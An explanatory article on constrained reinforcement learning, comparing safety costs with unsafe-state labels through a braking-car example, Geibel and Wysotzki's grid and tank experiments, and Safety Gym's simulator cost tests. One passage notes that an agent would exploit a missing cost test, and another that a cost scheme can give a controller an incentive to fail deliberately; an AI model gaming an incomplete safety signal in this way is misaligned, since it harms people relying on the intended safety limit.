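# Safety-cost signals and unsafe-state labels in constrained reinforcement learning

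## What a safety cost and an unsafe-state label are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some of the errors do damage when the agent controls a robot, a chemical plant or a car. Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep such damage rare or absent, during training and afterwards. The agent therefore needs a signal of what counts as unsafe. The environment can return a number called the safety cost alongside the reward at each step. Or someone can label states, or whole stretches of behaviour, as safe or unsafe, and the agent learns to recognise the unsafe ones.

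A car standing 40 m from a wall can illustrate the basic terms. A line crosses the road 3 m before the wall. Every tenth of a second, the agent observes the *state*, here the car's distance to the wall and its speed, and picks an *action*: accelerate at 4 m/s² up to a top speed of 15 m/s, coast, or brake at 8 m/s². The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. After every step, the agent receives a *reward* of −1 until the car has crossed the line and 0 from then on, so the total reward is higher if the car crosses sooner. An *episode*, or trajectory, is one run from the start until the car halts beyond the line or hits the wall.

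This reward does not penalize hitting the wall. A car that accelerates all the way crosses the line after about 4.3 seconds and then crashes at full speed, while the fastest car that can still stop in time takes about 4.6 seconds. The policy with the highest reward therefore crashes in every episode to finish about three steps sooner.

### A cost and a budget

The *safety cost* is a nonnegative number, separate from the reward, that measures unsafe behaviour at each step. For the car, it could be 1 at the step when the bumper touches the wall and 0 at every other step. The designer then sets a *cost budget*, an upper limit on the total cost, which is usually averaged over episodes.

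Together these make up a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is any problem like the car's, in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds the cost and the limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it in this form:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

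Here π is the policy, r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, T is the last step, d is the budget, and E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The same mathematics applies to costs that have nothing to do with danger. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a controller that minimises one cost while keeping others under their limits, and his examples were delays, losses and throughput.

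If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, the expected total cost is the probability of a crash, and d = 0.01 allows one crash in a hundred episodes. The optimal policy may well use that allowance. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that the best policy in a CMDP sometimes has to choose between actions at random to meet a limit exactly. For the car, such a policy brakes in time in 99 episodes out of a hundred and drives into the wall in the remaining one, because the crash saves three steps and only a limit of d = 0 would rule it out.

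The scale of the cost also matters. If the cost of a crash is the impact speed in metres per second, a budget of 0.1 permits one crash at 10 m/s or ten crashes at 1 m/s in a hundred episodes. This gives the agent a reason to brake even when it can no longer avoid crashing, which a flat cost of 1 per crash does not.

### A set of states to keep out of

The alternative starts with a set of unsafe states, which for the car are those where the distance to the wall is zero. An *unsafe-state label* marks, yes or no, whether a state is in that set. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) count a system as safe if it never enters the unsafe set from any permitted starting state. This strict form of the requirement involves no averaging or budget.

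*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists two softer forms, a limit on the expected number of steps in unsafe states and a limit on the probability that an episode contains any such step. The first is a CMDP with an *indicator cost* that is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so one can rewrite labels as costs. The two limits are not interchangeable. If the simulation continues after a crash and the car rests against the wall for 20 steps, one crash in a hundred episodes gives a probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.2. The probability can never exceed the expected count, so capping the count also caps the probability, perhaps more tightly than the designer intended.

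Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) gave an early account of safety as avoidance in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted an agent to explore the controls of an industrial plant without ever damaging it. They call a transition (a state, an action, the resulting reward and the next state) "fatal" if its reward falls below a threshold τ, and an action fatal if it has any chance of producing such a transition. In their test problem, a simplified gas turbine, τ was −1.

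Ray and colleagues later cited this work for a definition in which humans label the states of the environment as safe or unsafe, but the original contains no such labelling. It determines whether a transition is fatal by comparing the reward with a threshold. The researchers wrote the reward function and chose the threshold beforehand. In one of the two experiments, a teacher also supplied a run of 324 transitions, which the agent used to learn a backup controller that returns the plant to familiar states. The teacher did not judge which states were safe.

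### What carries the mark, who gives it, and in what form

The mix-up is understandable, since "cost" and "label" each suggest answers to several questions at once, and the answers can vary independently.

A safety cost or unsafe label can apply to an action as well as a state. A drone's altitude corridor constrains only states, but a torque limit on a robot arm constrains actions, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that exceeding it even once can damage the hardware irreversibly. A *trajectory label* is a single yes-or-no judgement on a whole episode or segment that doesn't identify which step was at fault. Someone who watches the car accelerate into the wall and labels the recording "unsafe" has judged about 45 steps together, and the agent has to work out which of them mattered.

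A safety cost or unsafe-state label can come from simulator code, a sensor or a person. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks released by Ray and colleagues, code checks whether the robot has touched a fragile object or driven into a forbidden circle. On a real car, a contact sensor could detect collisions. A person watching a video could also spot them, and could judge things nobody has written a check for, such as whether the car frightened a passenger. Once written, code can label every step with almost no further effort, whereas each human judgement takes someone's time.

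A safety cost often carries no more information than an unsafe-state label. By default, each cost in Safety Gym is 1 when the robot does the unsafe thing and 0 otherwise, which is equivalent to a yes-or-no label. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) likewise uses a numerical safety signal, c(s), only to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. Hans and colleagues instead started with a graded number and used the threshold to turn it into a yes-or-no label. Their number was the reward itself, whereas Ray and colleagues would keep a separate cost.

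### Unsafe and unrecoverable states

Now suppose the car is 10 m from the wall and can brake at 8 m/s². Stopping from a speed v takes v²/16 metres. At 10 m/s the car needs 6.25 m, so it stops with 3.75 m to spare. At 15 m/s it needs about 14 m, so even if it brakes with full force from this moment on, it will hit the wall about 0.9 seconds later, still moving at 8 m/s. No action can prevent this collision, even though it has not happened yet.

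An *unrecoverable state* is not yet unsafe, but no sequence of actions from it avoids an unsafe state. At 10 m from the wall, a state is unrecoverable if the speed is above 12.6 m/s. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) describes how the set of unrecoverable states grows with speed. At walking pace the set is barely larger than the obstacle, but stopping distance increases with the square of the speed, so the set soon extends far in front of the wall. Roboticists usually call these states *inevitable collision states*, after a paper of that title, while Hans and colleagues call them "supercritical".

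The definitions differ when an action's outcome is random. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, and calls a state irrecoverable if every sequence of actions from it ends in a violation. Hans and colleagues (2008) call a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never happen. Suppose the brakes fail once in a thousand stops. The car at 10 m/s will almost certainly stop in time, but its state is already supercritical under the 2008 definition. That definition could leave very few states in which a plant with random outcomes can operate.

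Judged only by its current reward, an unrecoverable state of the gas turbine can look like one of the best available. The agent raises or lowers the fuel in steps of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. More fuel brings more power and more reward, but whenever the fuel is above 0.5, a vibration in the combustion chamber called "humming" grows from step to step. By the paper's equations, the transition into a state with fuel at 0.9 and humming at 3 earns a reward of about 2.9, far above the fatal threshold of −1. Even if the agent then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming climbs to 5.1, 8.2 and 12.2, and the third transition is fatal, with a reward of −3.6.

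Costs and labels normally don't mark irrecoverable states. The simplest safety term for autonomous driving described in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. Thomas and colleagues ask the engineer to specify the violations but not the irrecoverable states, which they say would require knowing the system's dynamics. With this kind of supervision, the car at 15 m/s has a cost of 0 and a label of "safe" until it touches the wall.

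The agent still has to learn which earlier decisions caused the collision. A common tool for this is a *safety critic*, a learned function that predicts future safety cost, or the probability of reaching an unsafe state, from a state and an action. A perfect critic for the indicator cost would output 1 for the car at 15 m/s whatever it does next. For the car at 10 m/s, the output would depend on the policy, because the car can coast for three more steps and still avoid a collision, but not four. Hans and colleagues trained a similar function, which estimates the lowest reward still to come if the agent takes a given action and then hands over to the backup controller. In both of their experiments, the agent avoided fatal transitions while exploring.

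How strong a mark at the collision must be in order to deter the agent from the earlier mistake depends on the delay between them. Thomas and colleagues worked this out for an agent that receives a reward of −C at every step, forever, once it has entered an unsafe state. An optimal policy never chooses an action that leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state, as long as a safe action is available, if

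$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, H* is the largest number of steps that can pass between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward a little for each step of delay. The car's rewards lie between −1 and 0, and it needs at most 1.9 seconds to stop, so H* is 19. With γ = 0.99 a penalty of just over 1.2 suffices. With γ = 0.9 it has to exceed 7.4, since the collision is by then a heavily discounted event. The guarantee holds for an agent that knows the dynamics exactly. An agent still learning them may have to crash a number of times first.

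Designers can instead mark the danger earlier. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost for highway merging that rises as the nearest vehicle gets closer, because collisions are too rare in short simulations to measure changes in safety. But distance alone ignores speed, so a car 10 m from the wall gets the same cost at 10 m/s as at 15 m/s. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* describes time to collision as more suitable, and it does distinguish these two cases, giving 1 second for the slower car and 0.67 seconds for the faster one. However, a car 20 m from the wall at 20 m/s also has 1 second left, and it can't stop in time because it needs 25 m.

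A cost or label that gets all of these cases right has to account for the braking distance and, for a real vehicle, the tyres and the road. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate from recordings of extreme driving whether a car can stay safe over a coming period, and they use that estimate as a continuous cost. A driving instructor makes a similar judgement when he shouts well before the car reaches the wall. If he labels the states, he may mark the one at 15 m/s unsafe after all, and his label then contains part of the prediction that the agent would otherwise have to learn.

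## Error states rewritten as a cost: Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world and tank

A set of unsafe states can be turned into a safety cost constraint that permits the same policies, provided that the cost follows a few rules. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, posed the problem of maximizing discounted reward in decision processes with "fatal" states while keeping the probability of ever entering one below a user-set limit. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, gave a short proof that this probability is an expected total cost, then tested a learning algorithm based on that result on a small grid and a simulated chemical tank.

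Geibel and Wysotzki had in mind a plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure rises too far, and whose reward is its yield. An engineer could subtract a large number from the reward for an explosion, and the best policy would then generally avoid one. But the engineer couldn't tell from the size of the penalty how likely an explosion remains. Geibel and Wysotzki also thought it inappropriate to weigh an explosion against the yield when human lives are at stake. They therefore kept the danger out of the reward and let the user set an acceptable probability of an explosion, ω.

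### One unit of cost per failure

The unsafe states, which the paper calls error states, end the episode. Other states, such as a goal, may end it too. In both cases the agent then moves to an extra state, η, where nothing further happens. The cost is 1 on the step from an error state to η and 0 on every other step.

The *risk* of a policy π from a starting state x is the probability that the episode ever reaches the set Φ of error states:

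$$\rho^\pi(x) = P_\pi\big(x_t \in \Phi \text{ for some } t \,\big|\, x_0 = x\big)$$

Now take the total cost C of one episode. If the episode reaches an error state, it ends there, so the agent leaves an error state exactly once and C = 1. If it never reaches one, C = 0. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} c_t \,\Big|\, x_0 = x\Big] = 1\cdot P(C=1) + 0\cdot P(C=0) = \rho^\pi(x)$$

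A budget d on the expected total cost is thus the same constraint as a limit ω = d on the probability of failure. This holds because the total cost of every failing episode is exactly 1. No episode can incur the cost twice, all error states have the same cost, and without a discount a late failure counts as much as an early one. Assigning the cost on leaving an error state, rather than on entering it, matters only for an episode that starts in one. Such an episode has a risk of 1 by definition but never enters the set, so a cost on entry would not count it.

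### Weighing reward against risk

To find a good policy within the limit, Geibel and Wysotzki combine the two quantities into one objective:

$$V^\pi_\xi(x) = \xi\, V^\pi(x) - \rho^\pi(x)$$

V is the expected reward, discounted or not, and ξ is a weight of zero or more. For every state and action, the agent keeps one estimate of future reward and another of future risk. The risk estimate functions as a safety critic, though it isn't called one. In each state, the agent prefers the action with the highest weighted difference, and if two actions tie, it takes the one with the higher estimated reward. After each step, it moves each estimate towards what it has just observed plus the corresponding estimate for the next state.

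Training starts at ξ = 0, where reward only breaks ties and the agent learns the least risky policy it can find. If even that policy exceeds ω, the user has set ω too low. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ a little, retrains from the existing estimates, and repeats until the risk from one of the relevant starting states exceeds ω. Most later methods weight the cost instead of the reward and call the weight a *Lagrange multiplier*. They raise it while the policy exceeds the budget and lower it otherwise. Dividing the objective by ξ gives that form, with a multiplier of 1/ξ.

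The same division shows how close the method is to the penalty its inventors rejected. If reward and risk have the same discount factor, maximising ξr − c at every step is equivalent to maximising r − c/ξ. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty of 1/ξ per failure, and the best deterministic policies are the same. However, the engineer specifies ω instead of guessing the penalty, and the algorithm searches for the corresponding penalty.

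The search can miss good policies. Suppose there are only three: a cautious one with value 0 and risk 0, a middling one with value 0.4 and risk 0.1, and a bold one with value 1 and risk 0.2. With ω = 0.1, the middling policy is the best one permitted. But the cautious policy has the highest weighted score when ξ is below 0.2, and the bold one does when ξ is above 0.2, so no weight selects the middling policy and the algorithm returns the cautious one. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between the cautious and bold policies would do better than the middling policy, with a value of 0.5 at a risk of 0.1, but the algorithm considers only deterministic policies. Geibel and Wysotzki accept this in return for efficiency and predictable behaviour, and describe the result as feasible but in general suboptimal.

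### The grid world

The grid has six rows and six columns. The eleven squares of the left-hand column and the bottom row are error states. One goal is in the top right corner, far from the error states, and the other is beside them, diagonally next to the bottom left corner. The agent can move up, down, left or right, but with probability 0.21 it goes in one of the other three directions. Reaching a goal earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Entering an error state carries no penalty in the reward, but it ends the episode, so the agent can no longer reach a goal. The risk limit is 0.13 for every starting square.

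The policy with the lowest risk has an average value of 0.442. It sends the agent to the dangerous goal only from the two squares beside that goal, and otherwise the long way to the safe corner. The policy that maximizes value without regard to risk averages 0.46. It sends the agent to the dangerous goal from nine squares, and from two of these the risk exceeds 0.13 because the agent must walk along the error states for three steps.

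As the weight rose from zero, the algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two. This policy sends the agent toward the dangerous goal from five squares and stays within the limit everywhere. The least risky policy was already permitted, so the constraint can lower the average value by at most 0.018 here, or about 4%. The example illustrates the mechanism well, but it is a weak test of it.

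Geibel and Wysotzki discounted the reward but not the risk in this experiment. With unequal discount factors, the algorithm may oscillate between policies without converging, although it did converge on the grid. They also ran a version that learns from a discounted risk and uses the undiscounted risk only to decide when to stop raising the weight ξ. This version is guaranteed to converge at any fixed ξ, and it found the same policy. At ξ = 0.64, the equivalent penalty for a failure is about 1.56, compared with the reward of 1 for a goal.

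### The tank

The second test comes from chemical engineering. Two streams with fluctuating flow rates fill a tank, and the tank's outflow feeds a distillation column. The column works best at an outflow of 0.8, so the reward at each of 16 steps is minus the squared deviation from 0.8. The tank level starts at 0.4 and has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. Checking whether it is in this range gives both the label and the cost. At each step, the controller chooses one of 21 outflow rates between 0.55 and 1.05, and the level changes by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow.

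The average inflow starts at 1.8, falls to 0.2 and recovers to 1.2. A controller that holds the outflow at 0.8 throughout gets the best possible reward, zero. But according to the paper's figures, this brings the average level to 0.74 after four steps, and the inflow varies enough that the tank overflows in roughly three runs out of ten. To reduce the risk, the controller has to let out more than 0.8 early on, which lowers its reward.

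Li and colleagues published a mostly analytical solution in 2002. It assumes normally distributed inflows and linear dynamics, and it fixes the whole schedule of outflows in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki compared it with two kinds of learned controller, one that also follows a fixed schedule and one that can read the tank level. They trained each kind ten times and tested every policy in 1,000 runs. The table gives the average squared deviation from the ideal outflow, summed over a run, so lower is better.

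| Controller | Reads the tank level | Failure limit 20% | Failure limit 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | no | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned fixed schedule | no | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned feedback controller | yes | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The feedback controller is clearly the best, but it uses information that a fixed schedule cannot. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one did better at the 20% limit and worse at the 10% limit. The learned schedule kept the level in range with a probability of at most 0.99, while Li and colleagues reported 0.999.

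Learning has the advantage of requiring neither linear dynamics nor a particular distribution. In a harder version of the problem, the concentrations of two substances also have to stay in range, and the inflow concentrations follow a distribution with two peaks. The algorithm again produced a range of policies that trade off reward against risk, but the lowest risk it reached was 0.062, so it found no policy that would meet a 5% limit. Geibel and Wysotzki suspect that the controller could do better if it also measured the inflows.

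The tank also shows why Geibel and Wysotzki separated risk from the reward. "Risk-sensitive" reinforcement learning had mostly meant avoiding variation in the reward or its worst outcomes. They tried one such method, by Neuneier and Mihatsch, and found that its risk parameter had no effect. Holding the outflow at 0.8 gives the same perfect reward in every run, so by that measure it has no risk, however often the tank overflows.

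### What the agent has to observe

Fixed schedules raised a further difficulty. A schedule depends only on time, so a clock seems a natural choice for the agent's entire state. A clock is enough for the reward, because the deviation from 0.8 depends only on the chosen action.

The clock and the next action are not enough to determine the risk. Suppose one controller chooses the lowest outflow for the first three steps and another chooses the highest. The clock reads 3 in both cases, but the tank level averages 0.745 under the first controller and 0.595 under the second. Even at maximum outflow, the first tank will probably overflow on the next step, while the second still has room. The chance of incurring the cost depends on what happened earlier, so the problem is no longer a Markov decision process.

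Geibel and Wysotzki fixed this by adding all past actions to the state. This added 15 numbers by the last step and made learning harder, and the lowest estimated risk was 0.021. Reading the tank level worked much better. The level is not quite sufficient either, because inflows in neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.95, so a high inflow is likely to follow another. Adding the levels of the two previous steps improved the weighted objective for many values of ξ.

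An agent can learn to predict a risk only from observations that bear on it, even when the label is as clear and easy to check as whether the tank level is above 0.75.

### Episodes that continue after a failure

The proof relied on error states ending the episode. If the simulation continues instead, the expected count of unsafe steps can exceed the probability of failure, as it did for the car resting against the wall. Two policies can also have the same expected count but very different probabilities of failure. Suppose policy A enters the unsafe set in 10% of episodes and stays there for ten steps each time, while policy B enters it in every episode for one step. The expected cost is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 for A and 1 × 1 = 1.0 for B, so a CMDP with a budget of 1.0 permits both, even though A fails with probability 0.1 and B with probability 1.0.

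Whether this matters depends on the harm. If the unsafe set is an area with high radiation and every second inside it damages the robot's electronics, the two policies do the same damage and the count is the right measure. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends indicator costs because the budget, divided by a constant that depends on the discount and the episode length, is then the desired rate at which some behaviour occurs. In undiscounted episodes of 100 steps, A and B both have a rate of 1%. But if the unsafe set is the bottom of a staircase, B destroys a robot in every episode.

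Wachi and colleagues put the relation in general terms. They call one type of constraint *transformable* into another if, for any constraint of the first type, some constraint of the second type permits exactly the same policies. A limit on expected steps in an unsafe set is transformable into a CMDP by means of an indicator cost. For a limit on the probability of any visit, they prove only that the expected count is an upper bound. With U as the unsafe set and H as the last step,

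$$P\big(s_h \in U \text{ for some } h\big) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} P(s_h \in U) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}(s_h \in U)\Big]$$

The first step is Boole's inequality: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The second step holds because the average of an indicator is the probability of the event it marks. The expected count only bounds the probability of entry from above, so they call it a *conservative approximation*. Policy A, for example, just meets a 10% limit on the probability of entry, but it would have to enter in only 1% of episodes to bring its expected count down to 0.1.

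*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the cumulative constraint as the more lenient of the two, but that depends on the budget. At the same numerical limit and without a discount, counting steps is at least as strict as constraining the probability, but a budget of 1.0 lets policy B fail every time. The paper also derives bounds that favour constraining the probability directly, and reports that this gives a better trade-off between reward and safety.

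If only the first entry incurs a cost, the equality holds again, with an expected cost of 0.1 for A and 1.0 for B. The environment then has to track whether an entry has already happened. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, do this by adding two flags to the state. The first is 1 until the system leaves the safe set, and 0 forever after. The second is 1 only at the step where the first flag drops to 0. Because this happens at most once per episode, the expected sum of the second flag equals the probability of ever violating the constraint, even over an infinite horizon. For tasks of fixed length, the first flag is enough, because its expected value at the end is the probability that the system stayed safe. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses this approach.

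The flags belong in the state for the same reason as the tank level. Without them, two visits to the same unsafe position could have different costs, and the agent couldn't tell the visits apart.

If only the first entry into an unsafe state incurs a safety cost, the agent has no further safety reason to avoid such states afterwards, and failing may even lower its other costs. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) gives a small example with two actions. One has no cost but always leads to an unsafe trajectory, while the other has a cost of 1 and leads to a safe trajectory half the time. If at least 40% of runs must be safe, the controller with the lowest expected cost takes the second action in 80% of runs and deliberately fails in the rest. The paper's solution is to measure performance over the safe trajectories only.

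The controller in the tank problem has the same incentive. Geibel and Wysotzki set the future reward after an overflow to zero because the controller could then hold the outflow at 0.8, since further violations make no difference to the constraint. But zero is the highest possible reward, so an overflow spares the controller any deviation it would otherwise have had to make later. On the grid, the agent has the opposite incentive, because it can no longer reach the goal once it enters an error state.

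### Discounts and graded costs

Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount the future, and many discount safety costs as well. With a discount factor of 0.99, a first entry into an error state at step 100 counts as 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366, so a budget of 0.01 allows such failures in 2.7% of episodes. At step 500 the factor is 0.0066, so a policy that fails at step 500 in every episode stays within the same budget.

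Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, worked out what a discounted cost measures. Their paper introduces SAILR, a method that overrides dangerous actions during training, and it assumes that an agent never returns from the unsafe set. They split the set into an entry state with a cost of 1 and a resting state with a cost of 0. The expected discounted cost then equals a weighted average of failure probabilities over all horizons:

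$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\, P_\pi(\text{failure within } h \text{ steps})$$

A CMDP with this cost is exactly equivalent to a limit on that average. Geibel and Wysotzki mention that the discounted risk can also be read as the probability of failing before the process stops, if it stops with probability 1 − γ at each step. That may be a sensible target for a machine that runs indefinitely and whose operators care most about the near future, but it understates the probability of ever failing, and the bound from Boole's inequality no longer applies. Wachi and colleagues define the limit on visits with a discount factor strictly below 1, but their proof needs a factor of exactly 1. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also note that a suitable choice of cost can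 imply a limit on the probability of failure without the two problems being equivalent.

Graded costs are a different matter, because in general no fixed set of unsafe states can reproduce them. Take again the car whose cost is its impact speed, with a budget of 0.1, and suppose that it can only hit the wall at 1 m/s or at 10 m/s. The budget permits the policies for which

$$p_1 + 10\,p_{10} \le 0.1$$

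where p₁ and p₁₀ are the probabilities of the two kinds of crash. Someone who wants to replace this by one unsafe set and one limit on the probability of entering it can put the hard crash in the set, the gentle one, or both. With only the hard crash in the set, gentle crashes are unlimited, and with only the gentle crash, hard ones are. With both in the set, the limit has to be at least 0.1, or else it would forbid a policy that crashes gently in 10% of episodes, which the budget allows. But then it also permits hard crashes in 10% of episodes, at an expected cost of 1.0, ten times the budget.

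One way around this is to include the running total cost in the state, as Sauté RL does, and label a state unsafe once that total passes a limit. This constrains each episode separately, whereas the budget constrains an average over episodes. Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, treats these as separate problems, one limiting the expected total and the other limiting the probability that a single episode's total is too high.

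These differences disappear when the budget is zero. A nonnegative cost has an average of zero only if it is zero with probability one. The plain count, the discounted count, the cost for first entry only, and any graded cost that is positive exactly on the unsafe set therefore all permit only the policies that have zero probability of entering that set.

### Equal constraints, unequal learning

Two signals that permit the same policies can still differ greatly in how easily an agent learns from them. Wachi and colleagues' definitions compare sets of permitted policies and do not measure how many episodes an agent needs to find a permitted policy.

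Timing is one reason. In the braking example, a car 10 m from the wall at 15 m/s can no longer stop. If its brakes are reliable and the episode lasts until the impact, every policy has the same expected total cost whether a cost of 1 is assigned on first entering such an unrecoverable state or on hitting the wall. But the earlier signal comes right after the decision that caused the crash, while the later one comes only after at least nine more steps in which no action could prevent it.

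It also matters whether the signal is attached to individual steps. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the agent a cost for each violating state, because this is more informative than a single yes-or-no label for the episode. The total cost is still zero exactly when the episode is safe.

Mestres and colleagues show what learning from the single verdict involves. Let F be 1 if an episode fails and 0 if it does not, and let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy's neural network. In its simplest form, their formula for how the probability of failure changes with θ is

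$$\nabla_\theta\, P(F=1) = \mathbb{E}\Big[F \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Each gradient in the sum is the direction in which to change θ to make the action at step t more likely. The same F multiplies all of them, so the formula gives every action in a failed episode the same weight, including those after the failure. Over many episodes the errors cancel out, but the estimate is noisy. If the signal records the step of the first entry, the learner can at least ignore the actions after it.

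Rare failures are hard to measure. If the true risk is 1%, a thousand episodes contain about ten failures, give or take three, so the estimate typically falls between 0.7% and 1.3%. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm has to make such an estimate each time it raises ξ. A cost that rises as the tank fills would give the agent some information in every episode, but at any budget above zero, limiting that cost would be a different constraint from limiting the risk of failure.

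Even conversions that preserve the constraint exactly may make learning harder. The 15 past actions in the tank problem made the risk well defined but gave the neural network a much larger space to cover. Removing the discount from the cost makes the expected cost equal to the probability of failure, but learning is then no longer guaranteed to converge if the reward is still discounted.

None of these equivalences limits the number of failures during training. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* states that its learning algorithm becomes safe only once it has converged. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm starts by looking for the least risky policy, but its risk estimates can rise above zero only after the agent has reached error states. An overflow does no harm in a simulated tank, but they also propose the algorithm for learning on a real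 process, and they do not report how many times the tank overflowed during training.

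## Safety Gym: a cost channel supplied by the simulator

In the tank problem, the cost came from checking the tank level against two bounds. Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released at OpenAI in 2019, computes its cost in a similar way for robots that move among many objects. At every step, the simulator computes the positions of the robot and the objects, and a short piece of code checks the robot's position and contacts against a list of dangerous objects. The learning algorithm receives the result as a number alongside the reward.

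A designer builds an environment by choosing a robot, a task and any mixture of five kinds of dangerous object. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through but should not enter. Vases are small blocks that it should not touch or move, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects it must avoid. In some tasks the robot must press one of several buttons, and pressing the wrong one incurs a cost.

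The simulator returns a separate cost for each kind of object, plus a combined cost. If the robot stands in a hazard circle while touching a vase, both separate costs are 1. Depending on the settings, the combined cost is either their sum, 2, or 1 to indicate that something unsafe happened. Ray and colleagues used the second setting in their benchmark, so a robot that knocks over a vase inside a hazard circle gets the same cost as one that only crosses the circle's edge.

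Safety Gym supplies the costs, the algorithm determines how they add up over an episode, and the designer sets the budget.

### Writing the tests

By default, each of these costs is a numerical unsafe-state label, so someone has to decide what counts as unsafe and write a test for it. For a hazard circle, the test is whether the robot's distance from the centre is less than the radius. For a vase, the physics engine already computes which bodies touch, so the code only has to check for contact between the robot and the vase. Each test takes a few lines of code, whereas a person labelling one step per second without a break would need 116 days to get through the 10 million steps of a training run for one of the simpler robots.

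More complicated bodies need more careful tests. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark of this kind that runs on graphics processors. Its code checks a set of points along both parts of a two-part robot arm to determine whether the arm overlaps a hazard. For a six-legged robot that must keep certain legs in the air, it checks which feet are touching the floor.

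The tests can be this short because the simulator stores the exact position of every object. The robot perceives its surroundings only through simulated sensors, such as a lidar that measures how close objects are in each direction. The designer of a physical robot doesn't have these exact positions and has to add equipment to detect each hazard. A contact test might need a pressure-sensitive bumper, a forbidden zone needs a positioning system, and keeping away from people needs a camera and software that recognises them. All of these produce errors, so the agent would learn from a faulty cost. Most of the engineering work that Safety Gym saves is the work of building and installing this equipment.

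A test also covers only what its writer included. In the easier constrained version of Safety Gym's Goal task, the arena contains a vase, but hitting it incurs no cost. In CRAX's Push task, the robot incurs a cost for touching a hazard, but the block it pushes can pass through hazards without cost. Both omissions are deliberate, but an agent would exploit an accidental one just as readily.

### Choosing a budget instead of a penalty

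Like Geibel and Wysotzki, Ray and colleagues object to penalizing unsafe steps through the reward, because nobody can check in advance how safe a given penalty will make the agent. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may fail to learn the task at all.

*Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the release, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable despite the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

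CRAX provides some evidence for this argument. One method that Tomilin and colleagues tested, PPOCost, subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. At the lowest difficulty, its average cost per episode was 1 on a task with a speed limit and 151 on a task where the robot pushes a block between hazards, and the budget was 25 in both. PPOCost met the budget in seven of eight tasks at the lowest difficulty but only two at the highest, so a weight that worked for sparse hazards often failed when the designers added hazards or tightened the limits.

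The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ, and the policy learns to maximise reward minus λ times cost. After measuring the average total cost of recent episodes, the algorithm changes λ in proportion to the distance from the budget:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\big)$$

Here Ĵ_c is the measured cost, d is the budget and η is the step size. If the measured cost is 40, the budget is 25 and the step size is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.15, for example from 0.50 to 0.65.

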